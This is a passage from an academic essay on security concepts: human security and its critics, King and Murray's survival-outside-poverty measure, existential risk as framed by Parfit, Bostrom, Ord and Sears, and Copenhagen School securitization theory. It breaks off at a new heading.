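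NATO uses the term "human security" very differently from the General Assembly. An officer following NATO's approach might reroute a convoy to keep civilians out of danger, which could save lives. But the purpose of the operation may still be to defend an allied state. The army must then avoid harming civilians, but they are in a weaker position than if it were there to protect them.

After the Covid-19 pandemic began, UNDP returned to the subject with its *2022 Special Report on Human Security* (2022), which found that people's sense of safety was low in almost every country, including the richest. The figure that attracted most attention described feelings just before the pandemic and became the title of UNDP's press release, *6 in 7 people worldwide plagued by feelings of insecurity* (2022). UNDP calculated it from an index rather than by asking people directly whether they felt insecure.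 The index uses the World Values Survey, whose interviewers ask large samples in many countries about matters such as war, neighbourhood crime, losing a job and going without food. The share of people counted as insecure therefore depends partly on how UNDP combined the answers and what threshold it set.

*Violence, unsafe water world's biggest risks* reports a less alarming picture from another survey, the World Risk Poll, in which 34 per cent of people felt less safe than five years earlier and 27 per cent felt safer. This does not contradict UNDP, because the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded, and someone can feel insecure without feeling any less safe than before.

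Neither survey measures how much danger people are in. Wolfers distinguished the absence of threats from the absence of fear, and UNDP's results show the two diverging, since some of the people with the best health, wealth and education reported more anxiety than ten years earlier. Fear is a harm in itself and worth measuring, but it is a poor guide to spending. Gasper and Gómez note that fear often does not fall after a successful safety programme, and that responses to exaggerated fears can do more damage than the original threat.

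UNDP proposed adding solidarity to the Commission's protection and empowerment, based partly on a link between insecurity and distrust. People who felt more insecure were three times less likely to find others trustworthy, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *UNDP 2022 Special Report*. Insecurity could cause distrust, distrust could cause insecurity, or living in a dangerous place could cause both. A programme that builds trust might therefore not make people feel more secure.

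### Paris's objection

The best-known criticism of human security is still by the political scientist Roland Paris, who called the idea "so vague that it verges on meaninglessness" in *Human Security* (2001). He argued that it gives little help to officials choosing between policies or to scholars using it in research. The vagueness was politically useful, because it let middle-sized powers, aid agencies and campaigners share a slogan without settling their differences.

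An official with $10 million might have to choose between malaria bed nets, a flood wall and better police training. All three would protect people from severe threats, so human security is a reason to fund each of them. But the official needs to know which would do the most good, and a longer list of threats makes that harder to work out.

A broad definition of human insecurity also makes it harder for researchers to study causes. If the definition includes both poverty and civil war, they cannot test whether human insecurity causes civil war, because civil war is already part of it. To find out whether poverty causes civil war, they have to treat the two separately, and the general term does not help them.

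UNDP had left itself open to this criticism. Its report said that most people understand instinctively what security means, and printed answers that its field offices had collected around the world. A schoolgirl in Ghana wanted to walk the streets at night without being raped. A public administrator in Cameroon wanted to keep his post, provide for his family and have something left over to invest. Both wishes are reasonable, but a concept of security that does not distinguish between them is of little use for setting priorities. Wæver went further than Paris and denied that individual security was a separate concept.

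Paris suggested keeping "human security" as a label for a broad field of research on military and other threats to people and groups rather than to states. Much of the academic work since has fitted this modest proposal fairly well.

Gasper and Gómez reject the demand for a fixed ranking. Any threat can become the most important one in some circumstances, so they recommend alternating between broad surveys, which identify the priorities for a particular place and time, and detailed studies of those priorities. The team that wrote a 2005 report on human security in the Philippines, for instance, had to decide whether to study armed conflict or natural disasters. The recommended procedure is sensible, but the team still needed a common scale for comparing the two threats, which Paris said was missing.

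### Severe harm only, or violence only

In 2004 Taylor Owen, a Canadian political scientist, proposed limiting the list of threats by severity instead of cause. Any threat would count as a human security issue if it was severe enough to endanger the vital core of people's lives, whether it came from a militia, a flood or a virus. In a later article, which Gasper quotes, Owen put deaths from communicable disease at 18 million a year and deaths from military-style violence at several hundred thousand. He argued that counting only the violence ignores the individual in practice, even though the individual is the referent object in theory.

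Owen's threshold removes the Cameroonian's investments from the list and keeps the Ghanaian girl's safety. It also explains why the same problem can be a security issue in one country and not in another. A health ministry can handle a disease that kills 50 people a year, but one that kills 50,000 might overwhelm it. Someone still has to set the threshold, and governments will be tempted to set it high enough to exclude the problems they handle badly.

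A threshold is less useful to the official with $10 million to spend, since malaria, floods and violent crime could all be above it. Even a perfect ranking of harms would not show which policy would do the most good. Malaria may kill far more people than the police do, but if most people in the district already have bed nets, retraining the police might save more lives for the same money.

The narrow definition of human security is easier for researchers to use. The *Human Security Report 2005*, published by Andrew Mack's team at the University of British Columbia with support from Canada, Norway and other governments, counted only political violence. Until then the standard data had mostly covered wars in which a state took part, so the team commissioned researchers at Uppsala to also count fighting between non-state groups and one-sided killing of civilians. The report found that the number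 of armed conflicts had fallen by more than 40 per cent since the early 1990s, and it attributed much of the decline to UN peacekeeping and conflict prevention. Critics could check that explanation against the data. A 40 per cent fall in "human insecurity" in general would have been almost impossible to interpret.

Uppsala's figures for 2025 show that conflict has since increased again, and the same method detected the reversal. So the narrow version of human security can guide research, contrary to Paris's claim, although a critic could reply that "political violence" would have been an equally good name for it.

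Restricting the count to violence still leaves the problem of disease, because war can cause disease too. The International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, estimated that war in the Democratic Republic of Congo had caused 3.9 million deaths between 1998 and 2004, mostly from illness and malnutrition. A later edition of the *Human Security Report* argued that this was far too high, because it depended on a doubtful guess about how many people would have died in peacetime. Researchers can count people shot in a village much more reliably than people who died because the clinic closed. But for someone concerned with individuals, these indirect deaths may be the larger part of the war's harm. Gasper similarly argues that armed conflict affects almost everything else.

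### Years lived outside "generalized poverty"

In *Rethinking Human Security* (2001), political scientist Gary King and global health specialist Christopher Murray tried to put every serious threat on one scale. They defined human security as the number of future years a person can expect to live outside "generalized poverty". People are in generalized poverty if they fall below a minimum in any one of several areas of life.

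King and Murray suggested five areas: income, health, education, political freedom and democracy. They chose areas that people have considered important enough to fight over. The minimum income was $365 a year at 1985 prices, the World Bank's poverty line. The minimum for health was 0.25 on a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health), where quadriplegia scores about 0.2. The minimum for education was five or six years of school, and for democracy it was the right to vote in at least one free election, which could be local. They left the exact measure of political freedom to further research.

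The formula for one person is

∫ [1 − P(t)] S(t) λᵗ dt

where S(t) is the chance of being alive at time t, P(t) is the chance of being in generalized poverty if alive, and λ is a discount factor that can make distant years count for less. If λ is 1, all years count equally. Suppose that a woman is certain to live through next year and has a 20 per cent chance of spending it in generalized poverty. That year contributes 0.8. She has a 90 per cent chance of living through the year after, and if she does, a 50 per cent chance of spending it in poverty, so it contributes 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Over the two years she can expect 1.25 years of human security.

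A population's score is the average of its members' scores. Imagine a village of 100 people, each of whom can expect to live for another 40 years. Fifty are herders who earn $500 a year, fifty are traders who earn $900, and all of them are above the minimum in everything except possibly income. The village can prepare for only one of two threats. A drought would cut the herders' incomes to $400 for 20 years. A fever would kill ten herders at once. With no discounting, and averaging over the original 100 people, the results are as follows:

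| Income threshold | Average years with neither threat | With the drought | With the fever |
|---|---|---|---|
| $365 | 40 | 40 | 36 |
| $450 | 40 | 30 | 36 |
| $550 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

With the line at $365, the drought causes no loss, because the herders stay above the line, and the fever takes 400 years of life, or four per villager. The village should prepare for the fever. If the line rises to $450, the drought puts fifty people below it for 20 years each, which is 1,000 years, or ten per villager. The village should then prepare for the drought, even though only the line has changed.

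King and Murray admitted that any threshold is arbitrary, but defended theirs of $365 as so low that nobody could credibly deny that people below it were poor. That is a good reason to agree on it as a minimum, but it does not show that a fall from $500 to $400 is harmless.

The last row of the table is more troubling. At $550 the herders are already in generalized poverty and have no prospect of leaving it, so the measure gives their future years no value, and a fever that kills ten of them doesn't lower the score. At the time, about 1.3 billion people lived below the $365 line, and their deaths would lower the world's score only to the extent that they had some chance of escaping poverty. Similarly, everyone in a country without free elections would score zero for as long as that lasted, so a famine there could not lower the score. Counting a year in generalized poverty as half a year would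 avoid this result, but the choice of one half would need a justification.

Paris had a different complaint, that the measure does not count violence separately. People in a dangerous part of Belfast might score well on income, schooling and democracy despite a high risk of attack. This is only partly fair, because a higher chance of being killed reduces S(t) and so lowers the score. But a beating that leaves no severe disability, or years of being afraid to go out, would not lower it.

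Despite these faults, the measure meets Paris's demand for a way to compare threats. Two people who disagree about the drought and the fever can see that they disagree about an income line and can test how much the line matters. If the fever killed thirty herders instead of ten, the loss would be 12 years per villager, and the fever would be the worse threat at both $365 and $450. The parties need to agree on a threshold only if the ranking changes among the thresholds they consider reasonable, and more data will not settle that disagreement because it is about values.

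King and Murray counted only people who are already alive. They excluded future generations partly because, without discounting, the unborn would eventually outweigh everyone else and nearly all populations would get the same score. They also thought forecasts beyond a century were impractical. If a disaster killed everyone on Earth, their measure would count as lost only the years that living people could have expected to spend outside generalized poverty, and would leave out the generations that would have followed.

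## Humanity as an object distinct from the people who make it up

Most people who fear extinction care about both the deaths and the later generations that King and Murray left out. When people say that "humanity" is in danger, they may mean any of five things: everyone now alive; the biological species *Homo sapiens*; civilization, with its cities, institutions and accumulated knowledge; the whole line of generations, including those not yet born; or humanity's potential, meaning the good that people and their descendants could still achieve.

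A disaster large enough to destroy one of these would usually damage the others, so everyday politics rarely has to separate them. Some imaginary cases pull them apart:

| Event | People now alive | Species | Civilization | Later generations | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A war kills 99% and the survivors rebuild | Nearly all die | Survives | Collapses, then recovers | Still come | Mostly kept |
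| A war kills everyone | All die | Ends | Ends | Never come | Lost |
| Everyone painlessly becomes infertile | Live out their lives | Ends | Ends | Never come | Lost |
| A tyranny rules the world for ever | Live, mostly badly | Survives | Survives | Come, and live badly | Lost |
| People slowly evolve into a new species | Unaffected | Ends | Continues | Still come | Kept |

In the infertility case, very little of the loss falls on people already alive. Some would grieve for children they could not have, and the last generation would grow old with nobody younger to care for them, but almost no one would die early. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued in 2013 that the living would lose more than this, because much of what people do, such as cancer research, seems worthwhile partly because others will come after them. So even someone who cares only about living individuals has a reason to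 want the species to continue. But if this loss of purpose were the whole harm, falsely convincing people that babies were still being born on a distant island would remove it, and it is hard to believe that nothing would then be wrong.

Under a permanent world tyranny, the species is safe and scientific research continues, but nearly everyone lives badly and nobody can change it. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, imagines a version in which artificial intelligence has made the regime impossible to overthrow, but only its inner circle knows this. Everyone else still hopes for a rescue, which is reasonable given their evidence. Humanity could therefore lose its potential without most people finding out.

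### Parfit's comparison

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. In a world of 8 billion people, the first war would kill 7.92 billion, and the second would kill the other 80 million as well. Anyone who counts only the deaths of people already alive must conclude that the step from peace to the first war is 99 times as bad as the step from the first war to extinction.

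Parfit expected most people to see a larger difference between peace and a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity than between that war and one that kills everyone. He thought they were badly mistaken. Civilization began a few thousand years ago, and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years. If the last 80 million people also died, nearly all of human history might therefore never happen.

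Parfit's conclusion depends on three assumptions: that the survivors of the smaller war would recover, that later lives would be worth living, and that it is a loss if those people never exist. The last is the most disputed. It follows easily from totalism, which judges an outcome by adding up the welfare of everyone who ever lives. On "person-affecting" views, which hold roughly that an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone, it is much less clear what is bad about extinction beyond the deaths, because people who are never born cannot be worse off. Greaves adds that some philosophers give so much priority to preventing suffering that they might not consider extinction bad, and others think humans do so much harm to animals that extinction would be an improvement.

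### The hydrogen bomb and "mankind"

Parfit wrote of destroying mankind "as we now can". The idea of humanity as a single thing in danger comes in large part from the hydrogen bomb. On 23 December 1954 Bertrand Russell gave a BBC talk called "Man's Peril", the most celebrated of his many broadcasts according to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*. In July 1955 he published an appeal, also signed by Albert Einstein and nine other scientists, that later led to the Pugwash conferences on science and world affairs.

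*The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) asked its readers to set aside their nations and creeds and think of themselves only as members of a biological species. It described the destruction of London, New York and Moscow as "one of the minor disasters" of a nuclear war, because the world might recover from it within a few centuries. Parfit made a similar point thirty years later. The signatories feared radioactive dust, which had recently fallen on Japanese fishermen after an American test at Bikini and might reach everybody in a large enough war. They said nobody could rule out extinction, though they did not claim it was certain. Researchers now worry more about soot from burning cities, which could block sunlight and ruin harvests, but it remains doubtful whether even that would kill everyone.

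The signatories also saw a difficulty in their own appeal, because the word "mankind", they wrote, "feels vague and abstract", and people hardly grasp that the danger is to themselves, their children and their grandchildren. So after asking readers to think as a species, the Manifesto returned to individuals and their loved ones, much as the women at Greenham Common later did with their family photographs. Its resolution urged governments to settle their disputes peacefully. The signatories warned that abolishing war would require "distasteful limitations of national sovereignty". One of them, the physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, added a note that these limitations must have everyone's agreement and be in everyone's interest.

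Van Munster and Sylvest (2014), in *Reclaiming nuclear politics?*, group Russell with Günther Anders, John Herz and Lewis Mumford under their own label, "nuclear realists". The four never formed a school, but they all believed that a world of rival nuclear states would eventually destroy itself, and that policies based on national security could not prevent this.

Anders, a German philosopher, argued that the Nazi death camps had changed "all men are mortal" into "all men are exterminable", and that the hydrogen bomb had extended this to mankind. He thought the bomb was too big to count as a weapon, because a weapon is a means to an end and the bomb would destroy every end its owner might have. Mumford, an American critic of technology, attacked strategists who calculated tolerable losses in tens of millions. He had also written in 1948 that every nation belonged to an "ecological partnership"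 covering the planet, so for him the bomb was only one reason to think about humanity as a whole.

Russell and Herz disagreed about who should protect mankind. Russell wanted a world government with a monopoly of force, and wrote that people must submit to it or die. Herz, who had named the security dilemma, thought this was premature because people would first have to see mankind as a group they belonged to. In the meantime, he thought the superpowers should limit their aims and learn to coexist. He also warned that governments could use universalist language to pursue narrower purposes.

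More than seventy years later there has been neither a world government nor a nuclear war, but this is weaker evidence against Russell's forecast than it may seem. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 per cent in every year since 1955, the chance of reaching 2026 without one would have been about 49 per cent.

### Bostrom's and Ord's definitions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002. In *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being*, Hecker (2018) complains that researchers in the field write as though almost no one else had shared their concerns, although Anders, Hannah Arendt and Martin Heidegger discussed closely related questions after the war. Unlike those writers, however, Bostrom supplied a definition that distinguishes one case from another.

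*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) defines an existential risk as one that threatens Earth-originating intelligent life with "premature extinction", or with a severe and lasting loss of its potential to develop in desirable ways. Bostrom includes the word "premature" because the universe will not support life forever, and it would not be a catastrophe for a species to end after achieving most of what it could. He refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than *Homo sapiens* because he sees no reason why the boundary of a biological species should match what people have reason to value.

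The second half of the definition is easier to understand from the analogy of a single life. Bostrom's earlier *Existential Risks* classed death, severe and permanent brain injury and a lifetime in prison together as "terminal" for a person, because each destroys the chance of living the life that person hoped for. Bostrom's later article divides the equivalents for humanity into four classes:

- human extinction;
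- permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches "technological maturity", roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature that is feasible;
- flawed realization, in which it reaches maturity in a way that wastes most of the possible value and that nobody can put right;
- subsequent ruination, in which a good start is later spoiled for ever.

Toby Ord, also a philosopher at Oxford, defines an existential catastrophe more briefly, as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and an existential risk as a risk that threatens that potential. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) names extinction, unrecoverable collapse of civilization and unrecoverable dystopia as the ways this could happen. Ord uses "humanity" about as broadly as Bostrom does. *Are existential risks just about humanity*, by Convergence Analysis, quotes his explanation that the word does not exclude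 successors to *Homo sapiens*, or the value of animals and the environment.

Both definitions have moved a long way from the fear that everyone will die. Suppose 10 billion people lived in peace and comfort for a million years but decided, irreversibly, to stop developing technology at about the present level. The Manifesto's signatories would presumably have been delighted. Bostrom would class this world as permanent stagnation, and so an existential catastrophe, because its people gave up the far larger number of long and happy lives that mature technology might have made possible. Someone who thinks this world is good enough can still fear extinction and dystopia as much as Bostrom does, but needs a less demanding idea of humanity's potential.

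"Potential" also needs a definition. Greaves prefers to measure its loss in expected value, which weights the value of each possible future by its probability, and she takes immediate, painless extinction as the zero point. If potential meant the best future still possible, almost nothing would destroy it. She gives the example of a world dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown, where the best possible future is as good as before but the takeover was plainly a catastrophe. If a free future is worth 100 and a future under the dictators is worth 5, the takeover leaves an expected value of (0.01 × 100) + (0.99 × 5), or about 6, which is a loss of 94 per cent of the value of a free future. Greaves would count any event that removed a large fraction of expected value as an existential catastrophe, and she thinks either 50 or 90 per cent would be a reasonable threshold.

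### How low a risk has to be

A danger that seems small in any one year can be nearly certain to happen eventually. If the yearly risk of extinction is r and never changes, the chance of surviving t years is

(1 − r)ᵗ

At a constant 0.1 per cent a year, humanity has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century, but only a 37 per cent chance of surviving a millennium. Cutting the yearly risk to a tenth of that and holding it there buys ten times as long, and then the odds run out in the same way. Lasting safety requires the yearly risk to keep falling, and to fall fast enough:

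| Yearly risk | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.1% | 90% | 37% | Under 0.01% | 0 |
| Constant 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0 |
| 1 in (1,000 + n) in year n | 91% | 50% | 9% | 0 |
| 0.1%, halving every century | 90% | 82% | 82% | 82% |

In the third row, the risk falls every year toward zero, but the yearly risks still add up without limit, so extinction is eventually certain. In the last row, the yearly risks add up to only 0.2, so humanity has a good chance of surviving indefinitely.

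Ord calls a state in which existential risk is low and stays low "existential security". He estimates the risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six (AlterNet, *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance*, 2020). At a constant rate, that is about 0.18 per cent a year, which would leave humanity a 16 per cent chance of avoiding such a catastrophe for a millennium. In *The Precipice*, he therefore calls the present situation "unsustainable" and expects humanity either to reach existential security or to suffer a catastrophe within the next few centuries.

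The calculation is a little too pessimistic if nobody knows the true rate. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be zero or 0.2 per cent. The average is still 0.1 per cent, as before, but the chance of surviving a millennium is 57 per cent, because in half the cases there is no danger. The formula also doesn't show what would reduce the risk. Bostrom hopes that settlements on other planets would stop any one disaster from killing everyone, and that a mature civilization would have fewer dangerous technologies left to discover. But people would have to develop many of those technologies to reach that point.

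### Sears's framework

The Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears turned these ideas into a security policy in *Existential Security* (2020). Unlike Ord, he used "existential security" to mean a framework alongside national and human security, with humankind as its referent object. Its core value is humanity's survival. The threats it covers are "anthropogenic" (caused by human activity) and could lead to anything from the collapse of civilization to extinction. In the table, the last column is Sears's own, and the others follow the usual practice of the older frameworks.

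| | National security | Human security | Existential security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referent object | The state | Individual people | Humankind |
| Threats | Invasion, attack, subversion | Hunger, disease, violence, repression | Human-made dangers that could end civilization or the species |
| Protectors | The state and its allies | Each state first, then UN bodies, aid agencies and people themselves | States and global political institutions |
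| Means | Armed force, deterrence, alliances | Prevention, public services, empowerment | Comprehensive capabilities, mutual restraint, resilience |
| Time frame | Usually years or decades | Daily life, up to a lifetime | Many generations |

Mutual restraint might mean that rival states limit the same weapons, and resilience might mean storing enough food to last through several failed harvests. The protectors are the weakest part of the framework because they are largely the same states that build the weapons.

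It is also unclear exactly what the referent object includes. If the collapse of civilization counts as a threat to humanity, Sears is protecting more than the species. But a stable world tyranny might not count, since both civilization and the species would survive it. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) applies the framework to nuclear weapons and gives no value to futures in which advanced civilization has collapsed. Yet it would seem odd to call the future worthless if Parfit's 80 million survivors became contented farmers and their descendants farmed for a million years.

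Sears leaves out natural dangers such as asteroids. This makes practical sense because, as Bostrom argues, humanity has survived them for hundreds of thousands of years, so the risk in any one century must be very small. But an asteroid would end the species as thoroughly as a war, so it belongs on the list of threats, even if near the bottom.

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, question whether the idea of security can shift from the state to the planet without keeping the habits of national security. Like Daase, they worry about what governments may do once security covers risks as well as threats. A policy against everything that might endanger humanity could justify emergency measures almost anywhere. Bostrom's later proposals for worldwide surveillance suggest that this worry is plausible.

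### Do the older frameworks already cover extinction?

Sears claimed that national and human security both have serious limitations against existential threats, and that the national frame could make those threats worse. One reply is that no state survives the extinction of its people. In *Nathan Sears*, a tribute following Sears's death in 2023, Belfield (2023) concluded that "existential security is national security". Lewis-Jones agrees that national security depends on humanity's survival, and thinks states will adopt existential security only if they see it as in their national interest.

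This gives each government a reason to act, but the reason is often too weak. In the earlier example, a country of 50 million people faces a one in 100,000 chance that a virus mutates and kills everybody. Removing that chance would save an expected 500 of its own citizens and 80,000 people worldwide. If this required moving doctors and money away from the border, where 5,000 people might then die, a government that counted only its own people would refuse, although the world would gain sixteen times as much as the country lost. Counting the country's own future citizens would raise the 500, but the government would still be ignoring more than 99 per cent of the people at risk.

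Rivalry makes the problem worse, because a state may accept some risk to everyone in return for an advantage over an enemy. Nuclear deterrence is the standard example. Lewis-Jones cites war games of a conflict between the United States and China over Taiwan, in which 3 of 15 rounds ended in a strategic nuclear exchange with hundreds of millions of casualties. War games can't establish how likely a real war is, and even that many casualties would be far fewer than all of humanity. But the results support Sears's claim that governments pursuing national security could cause a disaster that none of them wanted. Defenders of deterrence would answer that there might have been more great-power wars without it, and even Russell and Herz conceded in the late 1950s that it had worked so far.

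Human security does better because it already includes everyone now alive, wherever they live. Nurse, in *Human Security and Existential Threats*, treats preventing existential threats as one of its main priorities. If Ord's estimate were right, and every such catastrophe killed everyone, the expected toll would be about 15 million deaths a year. The Commission on Human Security counted 22 million preventable deaths from accidents and illness for 2001, which is of the same order. Someone who accepted those assumptions could justify a large prevention effort without appealing to future generations. Human security also gives grounds for objecting to a world tyranny from the first day, whether or not it proves permanent.

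Human security and existential security differ most when the risk is small. A one in a million yearly chance of extinction has an expected toll of 8,000 living people a year, fewer than many ordinary diseases kill. Only someone who also counts later generations, or the value of civilization continuing, would rank it as a top priority. The infertility case is similar, because human security identifies little harm until the last generation grows old. Nurse's version mentions the well-being of future generations, and if those generations count fully, the two frameworks would recommend much the same policies. Sears is therefore right about both older frameworks as governments usually apply them, but human security could be extended to do most of what he wanted.

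### Sacrificing living people

If future people count as much as living people, there could be so many of them that their interests outweigh those of the living on almost any question. Bostrom estimates that if a billion people could live on Earth at a time for another billion years, there could be at least 10¹⁶ future lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth as much as saving 100 million lives.

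The official with $10 million now has a harder choice. Suppose the money could buy either bed nets that would save 2,000 people from malaria or a programme to monitor dangerous viruses that would lower the chance of extinction by one in a billion. The monitoring would save an expected eight people now alive, but ten million across all generations on Bostrom's figure. More disturbingly, the same arithmetic implies that a policy that killed a billion people would save as many expected lives as it took if it lowered the risk of extinction by one in ten million.

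Bostrom does not recommend anything of the kind. He proposes "maxipok", the rule of maximizing the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe, only as a rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity. He has in mind mainly how altruists should use limited resources, and he accepts that there are other moral ends. If those ends include a duty not to kill innocent people, that answers the case of the billion deaths. Such a duty does much less for the malaria patients, because choosing the monitoring programme leaves them without nets but kills nobody.

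Another common answer, which is often but not always right, is that the conflict seldom arises, because a world that neglects its sick and poor is also less stable and less able to cooperate against larger dangers. Similarly, laboratories that monitor for a virus that could end the species also detect ordinary epidemics. Bostrom thinks saving a billion lives would almost certainly matter more through its indirect effect on existential risk than through the lives saved, and he says this effect could be positive or negative.

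A better reason for caution is that nobody can measure a one-in-a-billion change in risk, or always tell whether a policy raises or lowers it. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp call the danger that a response will do more harm than good "response risk". For example, in the late 1940s, before the appeals that made him famous as a campaigner for disarmament, Russell argued that the United States should use its atomic bombs to threaten the Soviet Union into submission. If the threat had failed and the United States had carried it out, enormous numbers of people would have died, and the world might not have become any safer.

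Some defenders of humanity's future do not rely on the multiplication. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who valued the human future as a vast shared project of seeking knowledge, justice and peace, to which people owe some loyalty. On this view extinction would be terrible because it would cut the project short, a judgment that does not depend on counting 10¹⁶ unborn people. An official who agreed with Adams might still fund the monitoring programme, but would have no estimate of ten million lives to compare with the 2,000 that the nets would save.

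## What happens to a problem once it is called a security issue

The official with $10 million would find it easier to fund the monitoring programme if parliament regarded dangerous viruses as a security threat. Many people who want to broaden the idea of security hope for this kind of advantage. In the late 1980s the Danish political scientist Ole Wæver began to ask what else happens when a problem is called a security issue. He worked in Copenhagen with Barry Buzan, and other scholars called their group the Copenhagen School.

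### Security as a speech act

Some sentences do something merely because the right person says them. Saying "I promise" makes a promise, and saying "I name this ship" gives the ship a name. The philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that such speech acts are neither true nor false, but succeed or fail. Naming a ship fails, for example, if the speaker is a passer-by with no authority to name it.

In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver argued that a government representative who calls something a security problem claims a special right to use any means necessary to stop it. He compared this to raising a bet, because the government gains these powers if the claim succeeds but loses some of its authority if it fails. Small states may therefore keep quiet about threats they can do nothing about, as Finland did about the Soviet Union.

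Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde turned the idea into a method in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In the imaginary epidemic, securitization would go like this:

1. The health minister tells parliament that the virus threatens the nation's existence and that it will soon be too late to act. So far this is only a "securitizing move".
2. Parliament, the audience, accepts the claim.
3. The government breaks rules it would normally have to follow, for example by confining people who have committed no crime.

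No securitization has taken place if parliament rejects the claim, or if it debates the virus and votes more money for hospitals in the usual way. The 1998 book calls an issue debated and funded like this "politicized", meaning that it is a matter of public policy and people can argue about it.

*Towards a Theory of Securitization* (Stritzel, 2007) quotes a passage from the book that lists three conditions that make a securitizing move more likely to succeed. The speaker has to follow the "grammar" of security, which involves an existential threat, a point of no return and a way out. The speaker also needs authority with the audience, and the threat needs features that make it easy to believe. For example, a minister who can point to full hospitals across the border has a better chance of succeeding than a junior virologist with a worrying graph.

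The theory does not address whether a threat is real. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Tony Blair told the British public that Saddam Hussein's weapons of mass destruction were a serious danger, and the House of Commons voted for war by 412 to 149. The weapons did not exist, but the securitization succeeded. Its timing is less clear. McDonald (2008) notes in *Securitization and the Construction of Security* that, under the theory, it could have happened with Blair's speeches, the vote or the invasion itself.

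Stritzel traces this uncertainty to two theories that the Copenhagen School never fully reconciled. In one, calling something a threat is itself an act that creates a new situation. In the other, speaker and audience negotiate over what counts as a threat, and the audience decides. The second theory leaves open which audience matters when there are several, and how it applies to a dictator who needs nobody's agreement.

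Rita Floyd gives the audience a smaller role in *Securitisation and the function of functional actors* (2021). Floyd argues that the speech act warns those causing a threat and promises protection to those facing it, so these are its only true audiences. In Floyd's view, a government can go ahead without their consent. During the Ebola epidemic of 2014–15, many West Africans whom the emergency measures were meant to protect strongly opposed them, at first partly because they denied there was an outbreak. Floyd thinks a state's duty of care may require it to override such objections.

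### "Less security, more politics"

Wæver developed the theory while studying Cold War Europe. Communist governments treated much ordinary contact with the West as a threat to the survival of the state, which let them suppress it. Willy Brandt, the West German chancellor, tried to make these governments feel safer. If the West accepted the existing borders, the governments would have fewer excuses for repression, and more contact across those borders could be treated as trade or culture. Wæver called this kind of change desecuritization. He thought it helped prepare for 1989, when the communist elites lost confidence in their own claims and nobody wanted to call for order to be restored.

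This experience led him to the slogan "less security, more politics". Ordinary politics lets opponents speak, question the cost and reverse a decision, and treating an issue as an emergency suspends some or all of this. He also rejected the assumption that more security is always better. In his terms, a country with a security problem is secure if it has a response and insecure if it doesn't, but it is best to have no such problem. Sweden and Norway mobilized troops against each other in 1905, but today neither government gives much thought to defending itself against the other.

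Desecuritization does not always leave people better off. Lene Hansen's *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (2011) distinguishes four forms. A conflict may continue more calmly, as the Cold War did during détente. A new threat may replace the old one, or the parties may resolve what divided them. In the fourth form, which Hansen calls silencing, an issue drops out of politics and people who may still be in danger no longer receive attention. Hansen cites Megan MacKenzie's research on Sierra Leone, where women who had fought in the civil war missed out on the funding and attention that male ex-combatants received because officials regarded the men as a security problem.

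### The argument against new referent objects

Wæver's preference for less security led him to oppose most attempts to extend the concept. His argument has three steps:

1. The concept of security takes its content from what states do when their sovereignty is at stake.
2. Outside that practice it has no settled meaning.
3. Extending it to individuals or humanity therefore either empties it or carries emergency politics into new fields.

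Wæver warned that the concept of security could become too broad to mean much. His example was the work of the peace researchers Johan Galtung and Jan Øberg, who based security on the human needs for survival, development, freedom and identity. Almost anything can threaten one of these needs, so almost anything becomes a security problem. He also saw a danger in treating the environment as a security issue. Talk of security suggests an enemy, although pollution is mostly unintentional. It also invites central governments to take charge even where they are badly placed to act, and encourages people to blame foreigners for damage they are partly doing themselves. Wæver preferred Buzan's suggestion of treating the environment as an economic matter, so that producers and consumers have to count the damage as a cost.

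The first two steps of Wæver's argument are historically weak. He wrote that there was no literature or tradition of security "in non-state terms", but French revolutionaries had declared security a right of persons in 1789, and Adam Smith and Jeremy Bentham wrote about the security of individuals at around the same time. He could reply that this older usage has little influence on what a defence minister now means by the word. But he also accepted that the present meaning had emerged historically and might change, in which case his argument shows only that extending the concept was difficult in 1995.

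Wæver made one exception, for "societal security", in which a society defends its identity. He allowed it because a society that loses its identity fears it can no longer live as itself. Danish television, for instance, was then broadcasting programmes about Danishness as Denmark became more deeply involved in the European Union. If a society qualifies because one can say what its survival means, humanity should qualify more easily, since it is much harder to tell whether Danishness has survived than whether people have.

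The General Assembly's 2012 resolution is a good test of the third step. Its definition of human security was substantive, and because it ruled out the use of force, it did not bring emergency politics into new fields. But it gave no one any new powers, which were much of what had attracted people to the word "security". Wæver's dilemma therefore seems to hold in a weaker form, since a new use of "security" can avoid emergency politics but then loses much of its political force.

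Booth objected that the Copenhagen School treated the traditional, state-centred idea of security as timeless. McDonald agrees, and gives examples of people changing what security means. In the late 1980s Brazil's government stopped regarding the intact Amazon rainforest as a threat to the country and began to regard it as a part of Brazil that needed protection, so the forest was still a security matter. In the 1990s Turkey justified abuses against Kurds on security grounds. Amnesty International answered with *Turkey: No Security Without Human Rights*, accepting that security mattered but disputing what it required.

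Such arguments are possible, but it is hard to show that they work. Turkey lifted its last state of emergency in the Kurdish provinces in 2002, after it had captured the leader of the main Kurdish armed group and become a candidate for European Union membership. These events probably mattered more than a dispute about the meaning of security.

### People who cannot speak

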